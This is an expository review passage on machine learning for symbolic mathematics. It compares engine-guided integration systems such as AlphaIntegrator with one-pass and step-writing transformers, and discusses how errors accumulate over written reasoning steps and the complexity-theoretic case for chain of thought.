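AlphaIntegrator explored an average of 12.9 search-tree nodes for each integral it solved, compared with 25.6 for SymPy. Its five candidate steps included the one recorded in the test data more than 99% of the time. Because a solution takes many steps, even a 1% chance of missing the recorded step each time would leave about 8% of average-length solutions with at least one miss. The search can sometimes find another route when this happens.

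SymPy's score is a little odd, since the recorded solutions came from SymPy. The most likely explanation is that many of its failures are on the problems added with integration by parts, whose solutions SymPy never had to find in full. If so, part of AlphaIntegrator's four-point lead comes from a type of problem that it was trained on and that SymPy's routine handles badly. Still, the model clearly generalized to some extent. It solved integrals such as $1/\cos x$ and $\cos(2x)\tan x$, for which SymPy's rules were missing or incomplete, and Ünsal and colleagues reported several of these gaps to SymPy's developers.

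They then repeated the random-coefficient tests that Welleck and colleagues had used on Lample and Charton's model. In the last two rows, $f$ is a held-out problem and $k$ is a random whole number.

| Problem | One-pass model, Fail@10 | AlphaIntegrator, Fail@5 |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1\ln(k_2x)$ | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $k_1x$ | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $k_1x^{42}$ | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| $k_1e^{k_2x}$ | 20.8% | 6.2% |
| $k_1\sin(k_2x)$ | 19.6% | 0.2% |
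| $k_1\cos(k_2x)$ | 20.7% | 0.0% |
| $k_1\tan(k_2x)$ | 17.4% | 14.1% |
| $f/k$ | 12.0% | 0.2% |
| $k\cdot f$ | 5.8% | 0.1% |

Ünsal and colleagues think the main reason for the improvement is that their model doesn't have to learn arithmetic. It only has to recognise a pattern, copy a subexpression and choose an action. For the cosine, the model copies $k_2x$ into a substitution, and the engine then produces $k_1/k_2$.

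The tangent is the exception, with only a small improvement. Integrating it takes more steps than integrating the sine or cosine, because the engine has to rewrite it as a quotient and then substitute for the denominator. The paper doesn't explain the failures, but since the engine does all the arithmetic, they probably come from the choice of actions, from copying, or from a search that ran out of time.

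### Testing the claim about question-answer pairs

In their abstract, Ünsal and colleagues present experiments with state-of-the-art language models as a demonstration that fine-tuning on question-answer pairs is insufficient for integration. Their results don't show this, because they fine-tuned no language model on such pairs. They only prompted GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step before answering. In its solutions, it usually chose the right method and then made a sign error while integrating by parts or an arithmetic mistake.

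Those are mistakes in written steps. The 65.5% measures how reliably one small model from 2024 carried out such steps without an engine. It isn't evidence about direct-answer training, because the model wasn't trained that way for this task and didn't answer directly. The figure is also out of date as a measure of language models. *Generate, Verify, Refine* (Belyy, Zuriel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on about 1,500 hard integrals and found that the leading ones did well on their first attempt.

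All the evidence about question-answer pairs is in the robustness table and concerns a small network trained from scratch. The one-pass figures match those of Welleck and colleagues exactly, so Ünsal and colleagues evidently copied them from the earlier paper. Welleck and colleagues drew their coefficients from 1 to 100, but the caption in the AlphaIntegrator paper gives a range of 1 to 50. If the caption is right, the two systems were tested on different problems, and AlphaIntegrator's had smaller numbers. The held-out problems in the last two rows probably differ as well, since each system has its own data.

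The beam sizes also differ, and they measure different things. Fail@10 for the one-pass model means that it wrote ten complete answers and a program differentiated each one. AlphaIntegrator's Fail@5 means that it considered five actions at every step of a search, far more than five attempts in total, but returned a single answer.

The fairest one-pass figure to compare with AlphaIntegrator depends on whether the user can check answers. A user who can't must trust the one-pass model's first answer, which was wrong on 24.2% of the tangents and 28.2% of the cosines. If the user can check 50 candidates, the model fails on 13.9% of the tangents, slightly fewer than AlphaIntegrator, and on none of the problems of the form $k_1x^{42}$. It still fails on 10.6% of the cosines and 15.4% of the exponentials, against 0.0% and 6.2% for AlphaIntegrator.

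The comparison supports the narrower claim that, on simple integrals with arbitrary coefficients, a very small model with an engine is much more reliable than this one-pass model, even when the one-pass model gets ten times as many candidates as AlphaIntegrator considers at each step. A different range of coefficients might shrink the gap, but it would have to explain a fall from 20.7% to zero on the cosine.

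The cause of the gap is harder to identify. AlphaIntegrator's training data contain the intermediate steps, it runs its network many times for each problem, it can undo a bad choice, and its engine does the algebra. The one-pass model has none of these advantages. Ünsal and colleagues did not train the same network on the same 4.9 million expressions with only the final answers, a comparison that would be needed to find out how much each advantage matters.

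### Imitating SymPy's choices

An earlier project comes closer to a like-for-like comparison, and its one-pass model did better. In *SIRD*, Sharma, Nagpal and Balın (2023) built a dataset of two million pairs, each consisting of a function and the integration rule to apply to it. They took functions from Lample and Charton's forward-generated data and recorded which rule SymPy's step-by-step routine applied at each stage. For $x^2+2x$, the first label is the sum rule, then $x^2$ is labelled with the power rule and $2x$ with the constant-multiple rule.

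Their transformer has the same design as Lample and Charton's. It chose the recorded rule in 82.87% of the test steps, but most of those steps were easy.

| Rule in the test data | Steps | Model chose this rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 82,832 | 99.99% |
| Constant multiple | 43,190 | 97.99% |
| Integration by parts | 9,262 | 66.76% |
| Substitution | 16,759 | 57.40% |
| All others | 58,933 | 57.47% |

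Sums and constant multiples, which are obvious from the shape of the expression, make up 60% of the steps. On the other steps, the model agreed with SymPy about 58% of the time.

That figure probably underrates the model, because a problem often has several good first steps and the dataset records only one. A model that chooses a different good step is marked wrong. For example, $e^{\arctan x}/(1+x^2)$ becomes easy to integrate with either of two substitutions. Setting $u=e^{\arctan x}$ leaves the integral of 1, and setting $u=\arctan x$ leaves the integral of $e^u$.

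During integration, the model ranks the rules and SymPy tries them in that order, so SymPy can still recover from a poor first choice. The guided routine explored 16.7 branches per integral and took 0.21 seconds, compared with 94.2 branches and 0.48 seconds for the original. Time fell proportionally less than the number of branches, presumably because running a neural network at every step also takes time.

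Sharma and colleagues checked all final answers by differentiation, on 7,000 test problems from which they had removed hyperbolic functions.

| Method | Integrals solved |
|---|---|
| Lample and Charton's one-pass model | 97.38% |
| SymPy's step-by-step routine, guided by the model | 95.93% |
| SymPy's step-by-step routine, original order | 95.47% |

The one-pass model solved about 100 more of these problems than the guided engine. It had an advantage because it was trained on millions of problems from the same generator. The reference answers in that data also came from SymPy's main integration function, which can solve more integrals than the step-by-step routine but shows no steps. The guided engine can use only the step-by-step routine's rules. Its network can improve the order in which SymPy tries them, but it can't add a missing rule.

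Together with the robustness tests, this makes the first claim of Ünsal and colleagues look too general. A model trained on answers alone beat an engine with learned guidance on problems like those in the model's training set, but the engine did much better when the coefficients varied freely.

### Learning the order without labels

A model trained to copy SymPy's choices also learns the bad ones. *Replacing Heuristic Ordering with Learned Policies for Symbolic Integration*, a July 2026 conference talk by John, Barket and England, uses reinforcement learning instead. The agent tries rules and learns from the results, without ever seeing which rule SymPy would have picked.

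The agent's state is the function it has to integrate, and its actions are 24 integration rules. If the chosen rule applies, SymPy carries it out, which either finishes the integral or leaves one or more smaller ones. For $\int(x^2+2x)\,dx$, the sum rule applies and earns a reward, while a trigonometric rule does not apply and earns a small penalty. When a rule fails, the function stays the same and SymPy tries the agent's next choice. A wrong final answer earns a large penalty, and the reward also depends on how efficiently the integration finishes.

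One part of the network scores the 24 rules. Another part estimates the reward the agent can expect from the current position, which makes training more stable.

John and colleagues trained the agent on 50,000 expressions without labels. For comparison, they trained a second model to imitate SymPy, using the roughly two million labelled pairs from Sharma and colleagues. They report that the agent, though trained on far less data, performed better than the earlier models and needed 76.6% fewer calls to the integration function than SymPy's routine.

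The difference in data is a little smaller than it looks, because the agent makes many decisions on each expression and so gets many more than 50,000 training examples from 50,000 expressions. The engine has to run throughout training to supply them. But nobody has to produce solutions in advance, which matters for problems that existing software can't solve yet.

The same idea works outside calculus. In *Symbolic Equation Solving via Reinforcement Learning*, Dabelow and Ueda (2024) trained an agent to solve equations by suggesting transformations for its environment to carry out. Shafiq and colleagues point out that a poor suggestion may fail to solve the equation but can't produce incorrect mathematics. They contrast this kind of system with general language models, which write out their steps without a program to check that each one is valid.

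### Choosing a whole algorithm

A model can also choose one integration method for the whole problem and leave every step to the engine. Maple, a commercial computer algebra system, has 13 integration methods and normally tries them in a fixed order until one succeeds. Buchberger, Charton and colleagues (2026), in *SCML-2026*, write that algorithms in symbolic computation commonly leave many such decisions open, and that "every choice is correct" but some take far longer than others.

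Maple avoids some wasted work with guards, which are quick tests that decide whether a method is worth trying. Barket, England and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers to Predict the Applicability of Symbolic Integration Routines*, trained a transformer to make this prediction for each method. Where Maple already had a guard, the transformer was more accurate. The guard for PseudoElliptic, a specialised method, was especially poor. The method could solve only 2% of the problems its guard let through, compared with 63% of those the transformer let through. However, the transformers took about 0.09 seconds, while Maple's guards take around a millionth of a second, so the transformers have to prevent a good deal of wasted work to save time overall.

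Methods also differ in how readable their answers are. For $r^2\cos^2x+r^2\sin^2x$, Maple, trying methods in its usual order, integrates the two terms separately and leaves two products of sine and cosine that cancel each other. The answer is correct, but another method gives $r^2x$. Barket, England and Gerhard (2025), in *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms*, trained a model to predict which methods would work and then to rank them by the size of their answers.

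The way Ünsal and colleagues prepared the numbers is strong evidence for their explanation. They kept integers from −2 to 2 because these can change which method is suitable. For example, $(x+1)^1$ and $(x+1)^{-1}$ need very different treatment. They replaced all other numbers with placeholders that showed only how many digits each number had. In this form, $17\cos(83x)$ no longer contains the values 17 and 83, so a model couldn't write the integral. It can still choose a method, because the exact values rarely affect that choice. AlphaIntegrator's task falls between writing the integral and choosing a method, since its model doesn't calculate with the numbers but sometimes has to copy them.

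On 70,000 held-out problems, the best version picked the method with the smallest answer nearly 90% of the time. On 13,040 problems from a different source, Maple's test suite, it did so 73% of the time, and in about another 7% of cases its answer was within 10% of the smallest possible size. Many of the mistakes involved symbolic constants such as the $a$ in $1/(x^2+a^2)$, which the training data did not contain.

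A simpler version of the model had also done well on the held-out problems, but it barely improved on Maple's existing order when Barket and colleagues tested it on the independent suite. England (2026), in *Machine Learning Symbolic Integration Algorithm Selection*, concluded that a held-out portion of the training data is not enough to test generalization in mathematics. AlphaIntegrator's 87.3% comes from such a portion, so the same caution applies to it. England expects the better version of the Maple model to become part of Maple in 2027.

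### The limits of a fixed set of rules

An engine can't solve a problem if its rules don't lead to the answer, however well a model chooses among them. John and colleagues tested the reinforcement-learning agent, the model that imitated SymPy, and SymPy's own routine on 1,832 problems from the test suite of Rubi, a hand-written integration system with more than 6,700 rules. Each solved fewer than half of the problems, and they attribute this to the 24 rules that all three systems share.

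Other developers have written or copied more rules. SciML (2025), an open-source project for scientific computing, added more than 3,400 of Rubi's rules to a package for the programming language Julia. Symbolica, a computer algebra system, has over 7,000 rules and can show the steps it took to reach an answer, so step-by-step solutions don't require a neural network. SciML notes that rule-based systems aren't guaranteed to be complete, so even a list that long may have gaps.

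A learned policy doesn't scale easily to such a list. With thousands of possible actions, a reinforcement-learning agent tries most of them too rarely to learn when they are useful, and John and colleagues call this an open problem. Imitation has a similar difficulty with rare rules. In Sharma and colleagues' two million pairs, the rule for sums appears 827,305 times, the rule for exponentials twice, and one trigonometric rule only once.

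A one-pass model is not limited to a fixed list of rules. For example, Lample and Charton's model solved the integral that Mathematica and Matlab could not. The key step is rewriting the long polynomial under the square root as $1-(4x^4-14x^3+x^2)^2$. AlphaIntegrator's 45 actions can expand an expression or cancel terms, but none of them rewrites a polynomial in that form. AlphaIntegrator probably could not solve the integral, even if its model proposed the right substitution.

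Ünsal and colleagues call their actions "axiomatically correct", but the engine is ordinary software, and an error in one rule could affect every solution that uses it. For example, a rule that integrates $x^n$ as $x^{n+1}/(n+1)$ has to exclude $n=-1$. If a programmer forgot that condition, the engine would divide by zero, and training the model would not fix it. Proof checkers reduce this risk by having a small, carefully tested program confirm every step.

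Users can also check an integral by differentiating the answer. John and colleagues do this for each finished result, even though an engine carried out all the steps. Ünsal and colleagues write that their method also applies to step-by-step tasks that have no such check. The engine's steps would be more valuable in those tasks, but an error in the engine would also be harder to notice.

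## Simplifying and evaluating polynomials with written steps

In AlphaIntegrator, the network picks each step and an engine carries it out. A model that writes its own steps has to do both, so it can pick the right step and still get the result wrong. Such errors are easy to see with polynomials, because the rules are few and a program can check every line.

In *Analyzing the Nuances of Transformers' Polynomial Simplification Abilities*, Agarwal, Aditya and Goyal (2021) trained small transformers to simplify polynomials all at once, in coarse steps or in fine steps. For example, $(x+2x)(x+4)(2)+(5x)(3)$ simplifies to $6x^2+39x$.

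| Line | Direct answer | Coarse steps | Fine steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6x^2+39x$ | $(3x)(x+4)(2)+(5x)(3)$ | $(3x)(x+4)(2)+(5x)(3)$ |
| 2 | | $(6x^2+24x)+(5x)(3)$ | $(3x^2+12x)(2)+(5x)(3)$ |
| 3 | | $(6x^2+24x)+15x$ | $(6x^2+24x)+(5x)(3)$ |
| 4 | | $6x^2+39x$ | $(6x^2+24x)+15x$ |
| 5 | | | $6x^2+39x$ |

A coarse step can multiply out a whole product, while a fine step multiplies only two factors. The coefficient 39 equals $(1+2)\cdot4\cdot2+5\cdot3$, and a direct-answer model has to produce it without writing down any intermediate numbers. With fine steps, each new number requires only one addition or multiplication.

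### Evaluating polynomials with a scratchpad

*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the scratchpad as a way to give a transformer more computation on harder problems without changing the network. Theorists later proved that written steps add computing power. In one of the paper's tests, the model had to evaluate polynomials of degree three or less, with whole-number coefficients and inputs from −10 to 10. For $-7x^2+7x+5$ at $x=1$, the scratchpad lists the value of each term, −7, 7 and 5, and then the total, 5.

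They prompted a 137-billion-parameter model with four solved examples and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 polynomials.

| Format | Prompted (137 billion) | Fine-tuned (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 8.8% | 31.8% |
| Scratchpad | 20.1% | 50.7% |

Both rows use the same model and the same problems, a comparison that the AlphaIntegrator paper lacks. The scratchpad clearly helped, but the fine-tuned model still got about half of the problems wrong. One reason may be that the steps are large. The scratchpad has one line per term, so the model has to compute something like $6\cdot(-5)^3$ without writing any intermediate steps.

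The scratchpad model also gets more information during training, because its training examples include all the intermediate values. To test whether this explained the improvement, Nye and colleagues further trained models that had learned long addition with a scratchpad to answer directly. These models did no better than ones trained without a scratchpad. For addition, the benefit seems to come mainly from writing the steps while answering. However, the switch to direct answers was abrupt, whereas Deng and colleagues later developed a method that removes the steps gradually.

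Scratchpads also need enough training data. When Nye and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 374 programs to predict the output of Python code, the scratchpad version solved 5.1% of the test tasks, compared with 10.3% for the version that answered directly. With about 17,000 more training programs, the scratchpad version solved 17.3% and the direct version 5.1%.

A more recent experiment found a larger gap. Kera, Arakawa and Sato (2025), in *CALT*, trained transformers to multiply several short polynomials in two variables, with coefficients modulo 7 (only the remainder after division by 7 is kept). A model that wrote only the final product solved 31.7% of the problems, while one that wrote the running products $f_1$, $f_1f_2$, $f_1f_2f_3$ and so on solved 74.2%. Both had 100,000 training examples.

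A direct-answer model still reached 81.2% on this kind of problem when the coefficients were ordinary whole numbers, starting from values between −2 and 2. Kera and colleagues noticed that the direct models' training loss sometimes stayed flat and then dropped sharply, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

### When steps did not help

Agarwal and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. Their models trained on answers alone often did better than those trained on steps, especially with two variables. In the table, a step-by-step solution counts as correct only if every step is correct.

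| Problems | Direct answer | Coarse steps | Fine steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable, small coefficients | 96.0% | 95.0% | 98.9% |
| One variable, large coefficients | 83.7% | 82.1% | 82.5% |
| Two variables, medium coefficients | 95.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% |
| Two variables, more terms | 90.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |

*(All with formulas in ordinary notation.)*

Requiring every step to be correct is stricter than checking only the answer, but it probably made little difference here. When Agarwal and colleagues let a model continue from its own output, the model did not recover from a wrong step.

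The unequal amount of training is a bigger problem for the comparison. Each training example was a whole problem for the direct model but a single step for the other models. In the third row, the direct model was trained on 7 million problems before it converged. The fine-step model was trained on 4.4 million steps, which is fewer than a million complete solutions at the roughly six steps per solution that the reported error rates imply. The step models might have done better if they had been trained on as many problems as the direct model.

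The evidence on step size is also mixed. Agarwal and colleagues write that coarse steps usually gave the best model, which they attribute to fine-step solutions being longer. But when they searched more widely over model settings on four harder sets of one-variable problems, the best model without a calculator used fine steps on every set.

Adding steps that did no mathematics gave a clearer result. Before each simplification, the model had to copy out the polynomial and mark the part it would work on next. It rarely made mistakes in the marking, and its accuracy per step stayed about the same. But solutions became twice as long, and the share with no errors often fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

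More recent theory also suggests that steps can be too small. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) models each step as a choice among possible results. Splitting a problem reduces the error as long as each step still has many possible results, but past a certain point, further splitting increases the error.

### Handing the arithmetic to a calculator

With one variable, more than 80% of the errors typically came in the steps that multiply factors. To see whether the numbers were to blame, Agarwal and colleagues trained transformers on plain arithmetic with four-digit and nine-digit numbers. The models quickly reached 99% on addition but never got past 1% on multiplication, even after 2 million examples. (Four-digit multiplication has since become a standard test case for why this is so hard to learn.)

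They then changed the task so that the model no longer had to do arithmetic. For $(3x)(4x)$, the model writes $[3\cdot4]\,x^2$, and a calculator replaces the bracket with 12. The model still decides what to multiply and works out the exponents.

| One-variable problems | Model does the arithmetic | Calculator does the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Large coefficients | 84.6% | 95.7% |
| Coefficients up to 10,125 | 82.6% | 87.2% |
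| Higher degree | 90.8% | 90.5% |
| More terms | 79.5% | 89.5% |

The calculator helped a lot in two cases, somewhat in another, and not at all with higher degrees. Even with it, most errors came in the multiplication steps. Multiplying out brackets also means pairing every term with every other and collecting equal powers, and the models evidently had trouble with that too.

The same idea appeared that year in work on school word problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) reports frequent calculation errors in written solutions, and its models learned to call a calculator in the middle of the text.

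Models trained on steps did not learn rules that worked for all numbers either. One of Agarwal and colleagues' coarse-step models solved 95.3% of problems with small coefficients, like those in its training data, but only 33.4% with medium coefficients and 31.0% with large ones. Welleck and colleagues had found a similar weakness in a model trained on answers alone. Since the coarse-step model was trained on steps and still had this weakness, leaving out the steps can't be the only cause.

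Larger pretrained models can have a related problem. In *Learning Mathematical Rules with Large Language Models*, Gorceix, Le Chenadec and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on textbook-style examples of separate rules, such as collecting like terms and finding the roots of a quadratic, then tested it on word problems. Accuracy rose from 8% to 35% on problems where the resulting quadratic had no whole-number root. The original model had usually set up the right equation and then guessed a factorization, while the fine-tuned one used the general method. But what it learned depended on how the formulas were written. In problems about electrical resistors, it failed if the training equations had the form $A/B$ and the test equations had the form $A\cdot1/B$.

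### How errors accumulate

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, reported the best-known case in which written steps made a model perform worse. They collected 12,500 competition problems with worked solutions and fine-tuned GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model from OpenAI. Half of the training examples gave only the answer and half the full solution, so the same model could be tested both ways.

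| Training examples | What the model writes in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and full solutions | Answer only | 6.9% |
| Answers and full solutions | Full solution, then answer | 5.3% |
| Answers only | Answer only | 6.3% |

Training on solutions may have helped a little, though the 0.6-point difference is about 30 of the 5,000 test problems and could be chance. Writing a solution before answering lowered the score by 1.6 points. Some of that drop may come from the beam search, which kept 20 candidates for bare answers but only 10 for full solutions.

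Hendrycks and colleagues suggested a "snowballing effect", in which an early mistake in a solution makes the rest go wrong. They did not test this directly, and it is probably only part of the explanation, because these models often failed to use correct steps too. In another experiment, they gave a smaller GPT-2 model the entire human-written solution except for the final answer, and it still got only about 40% of the problems right.

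The simplest model of snowballing assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability $p$, that the steps are independent, and that the model never repairs a mistake. The chance that all $t$ steps are correct is then

$$p^t .$$

At 99% reliability per step, 50 steps all succeed about 61% of the time. At 99.9%, they do so 95% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around to get the number of steps that a model can complete with probability $s$:

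$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p} .$$

If each step is correct 99% of the time, a solution can have 69 steps and still have about an even chance of being correct. At 99.9%, it can have 693, so a small improvement in each step makes much longer solutions possible.

The formula fits the polynomial experiments well. On two-variable problems with medium coefficients, 97.35% of the coarse steps were correct, and the error rates imply an average of about five steps per problem. The formula then predicts 87% correct solutions, and the models achieved 88.5%. With 50 such steps, it would predict 26%.

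The assumptions are less realistic for longer texts. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025) object to applying the formula to every token, because only about 5 to 10% of tokens depend on distant context and the rest become easier to predict as the text grows. Reliability then depends on a limited number of important decisions and falls more slowly than the formula implies.

Sinha and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of this group, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 steps without an error. Accuracy on individual steps also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models'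 earlier answers and varied how many of the replacements were wrong. Models failed more often at step 100 when more of the earlier answers were wrong, and this was also true of larger models.

### Preventing and repairing mistakes

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a scratchpad stores intermediate results but does not check them. An engine like the one in AlphaIntegrator removes most of the risk of unchecked errors, and a search program can back out of useless steps. *Learning to Unscramble* (2026) applies this approach to simplification, with training data made by scrambling simple expressions and reversing the operations, much as backward generation starts from the answer. The trained system reduced all 103 test expressions from particle physics to a single term, including one that began with 178 terms. It needed beam search for 86 of the 103.

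A model that writes its own steps can get some of the same benefit by correcting itself. Suppose it makes errors in 1% of its steps but later corrects nine out of ten of them. It is then effectively right on 99.9% of steps, and its chance of finishing 50 steps with no remaining error rises from 61% to 95%. This assumes that it leaves correct steps unchanged.

The main change in later models is that their written steps are more reliable. Many of these models, which developers often call thinking models, learn through reinforcement learning to write long reasoning before they answer. When Sinha and colleagues repeated the experiment with wrong answers in the history on Qwen3 thinking models, accuracy at step 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because the models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

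The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, no model they tried, including two with over 600 billion parameters, managed more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5 never corrected itself, its result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps.

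Hendrycks and colleagues estimated in 2021 that, if the trend continued, a model would need around $10^{35}$ parameters to reach 40% on their problems. Models have since passed that score with far fewer parameters, and they normally write out their reasoning. The drop from 6.9% to 5.3% came from a weak model, so it doesn't show that written solutions are harmful in general.

Long calculations can still go wrong, so some recent systems repeat the operations where errors are a risk. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a language model working through MD5, a procedure that turns a file into a short fingerprint, in a 196-step transcript where one wrong bit makes the result wrong. To make the arithmetic on large numbers reliable, the system runs each basic operation several times and compares the answers.

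A correct line can also lead to a wrong one at the very end. In an example from *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), LLaDA, a model that can fill in several tokens at once, correctly reached

$$x^3+3x^2-3x^2+3x-6$$

and then simplified this to $x^3$, losing $3x-6$.

Shorter reasoning can also be more accurate in thinking models. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares several attempts at the same question and finds that the shortest is more likely to be correct. Choosing it instead of a random attempt raised accuracy on mathematics tests by 2.2 to 15.7 points on average, depending on the model. This doesn't prove that length causes errors, since a model that has made a mistake may write more while trying to fix it.

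### Equations without the prose

A written solution usually contains both formulas and explanations. Chung and Toshniwal (2026), in *Investigating Equation-Only Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to separate them. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school word problems with written solutions. Some versions of the training data kept only the equations. For a problem about an hourly wage, they looked like this:

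| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Numbers | $12/60=0.2$ |
| Descriptive names | hourly_rate / minutes_per_hour = rate_per_minute |
| Abstract variables | $v_0/v_1=v_2$ |

| Training data | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| No further fine-tuning | 83.24% |
| Full solutions with prose | 76.95% |
| Equations with numbers | 67.85% |
| Equations with descriptive names | 66.41% |
| Equations with abstract variables | 52.46% |

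Removing the explanations lowered accuracy by about 9 points, based on a comparison of fine-tuning on full solutions with fine-tuning on equations with numbers. Chung and Toshniwal report a drop of 17 points, measured from the original model's published score of 84.5%. That overstates the effect of removing the explanations, because fine-tuning on full solutions also lowered accuracy.

The loss in accuracy came mostly from the model writing the wrong equations, not from arithmetic errors. When a program recalculated the numerical equations, accuracy was 67.63%, almost the same as when the model did the calculation. Prose apparently helps the model work out which quantities belong together. Descriptive names seem to provide some of the same help, since accuracy was much lower with abstract variables.

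Earlier results on writing only equations as steps depend on the model. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) found that prompting large models to write only an equation before the answer helped little on GSM8K. But Kim, Lee and colleagues suspected that the many ways of phrasing an explanation confuse very small models, and in *Small Language Models are Equation Reasoners* (2024) they improved such models' arithmetic by training them on equations alone.

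These results don't show what would happen with polynomials. A problem like $(x+2x)(x+4)(2)+(5x)(3)$ is already a formula, so the model doesn't have to translate a story into one, and prose may matter much less. Chung and Toshniwal also did not train a model on final answers alone, so their results don't show how much the equations contributed.

A program can check steps written as equations, which matters because a model can give a correct answer without a valid derivation. In arithmetic modulo 2, for instance, $(x+y)^2$ simplifies to $x^2+y^2$. *Equality Saturation Guided by Large Language Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o found this answer but could not derive it through a valid chain of rewrites from a given list of rules.

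For word problems, such a check covers only part of the solution. In one GSM8K problem, a girl's parents give her \$15 and her grandparents give her twice as much. A program can confirm that $15\cdot2=30$, but it would also accept $15\cdot3=45$, because the equation alone doesn't show how much the grandparents gave.

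## Arithmetic expressions and linear equations

Written steps gave mixed results with polynomials, probably for mostly practical reasons. There is also a theoretical argument that a model that has to answer at once cannot solve some problems, however long it is trained. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) worked out this argument in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* for evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations.

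### Two tasks with eleven numbers

Both tasks use arithmetic modulo a prime number, which is 11 in the experiments, so the only numbers are the remainders 0 to 10, and each is a single token. Division still works. For instance, dividing by 2 means multiplying by 6, because $2\cdot6=12$, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. This setting avoids long numbers and decimals, so the difficulty lies in carrying out the operations in a suitable order.

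For the expression $1+5\times(1-2)$, a question-answer pair contains only the answer, 7. The version with written steps carries out one operation at a time and copies everything else:

$$1+5\times(1-2)=1+5\times10=1+6=7 .$$

Modulo 11, $1-2=-1$ becomes 10, and $5\times10=50$ becomes 6. The training data come from a form of backward generation. A program starts with the answer and repeatedly replaces a number with an operation that produces it. The written steps are these replacements in reverse order.

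For linear equations, the steps follow Gaussian elimination, the standard method, which removes one variable at a time from all the equations except one.

| Stage | Equations (modulo 11) |
|---|---|
| Problem | $2x_1+3x_2+3x_3=8$, $\;x_1+7x_2=0$, $\;2x_2+x_3=1$ |
| $x_1$ eliminated | $x_1+7x_2+7x_3=4$, $\;4x_3=7$, $\;2x_2+x_3=1$ |
| $x_2$ eliminated | $x_1+9x_3=6$, $\;x_2+6x_3=6$, $\;4x_3=7$ |
| Answer | $x_1=4$, $\;x_2=1$, $\;x_3=10$ |

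A direct-answer model has to go from the first row to the last without writing the two in between.

### Why a fixed number of layers may not be enough

A transformer layer processes all positions at the same time, so an operation that needs the result of another must happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how long a chain of dependent operations the model can compute before it produces the first token of the answer.

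Theorists make this precise with circuits, which are networks of gates that each turn some input bits into one output bit. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. TC⁰, the class that limits what a model can compute with dots, allows only circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows. Its threshold gates output 1 when at least a certain number of their inputs are 1, and a single gate can take the whole problem as input.

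The class NC¹ allows only gates with at most two inputs, but a circuit's depth can grow with the logarithm of the problem's length. Adding numbers in pairs, for example, takes three rounds for eight numbers, four for sixteen, and ten for a thousand. NC¹ contains everything in TC⁰, and most complexity theorists believe it also contains problems that TC⁰ does not.

Feng and colleagues start from an earlier result that TC⁰ circuits can do anything that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can do in one pass. They show that both of their tasks are at least as hard as any problem in NC¹. Evaluating arithmetic expressions is this hard because any logical formula can be written as one. If 1 means true and 0 means false, then "a and b" is $a\times b$ and "not a" is $1-a$. A model that could evaluate every arithmetic expression could therefore evaluate every logical formula,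 which is one of the hardest problems in NC¹. If such a transformer could do this at every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class.

The resulting theorem is that for any prime $p$, number of layers $L$ and polynomial $Q$, there is a length $n$ for which no transformer with $L$ layers and width at most $Q(n)$ can correctly evaluate all expressions modulo $p$ of length up to $n$. A second theorem gives the same result for linear equations, with $n$ as the number of variables.

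Both theorems assume that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which nobody had proved when the paper appeared. They also assume that each number inside the network has only about $\log n$ bits of precision. This is realistic, since actual models use 16 or 32 bits for inputs of thousands of tokens. With unlimited precision, one number could store an entire input, and some earlier proofs that transformers can perform any computation relied on this.

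For practical purposes, the most important condition is that the problems keep growing. The theorems don't give the length at which a particular network must begin to fail, and a network that fails on some expressions of that length might still get most of them right. The number of rounds needed to combine results in pairs also grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the expression's length. If a network needs ten layers for each round, 100 layers would in principle be enough for an expression with about 1,000 numbers. Deeply nested brackets don't change this much, because the work can be regrouped so that the number of rounds still grows only logarithmically. The theorems therefore give little reason to expect a large model to fail on an expression with six or seven operations.

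### What writing a step changes

Written steps get around the fixed depth, because the next pass through the layers can start from a result such as the 10 in $1+5\times10$. Feng and colleagues proved that five layers are then enough for arithmetic expressions of any length, and four for linear equations with any number of variables, with five attention heads per layer and a fixed width. For the proof, they designed the weights by hand. An attention head finds and copies a token from an earlier position, and the rest of the layer looks up results such as $5\times10=6$ in a stored table. Since each step changes only one operation, most of the work is copying. With enough steps, a network of fixed size can solve problems that theorists think no efficient parallel method can handle.

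The ability to copy matters as much as the steps. A recurrent network keeps only a fixed-size summary of the text it has read and can't look back at earlier tokens. The same paper proves that recurrent networks of constant size can't solve either task, even when they write the same steps.

### Direct answers and written steps in practice

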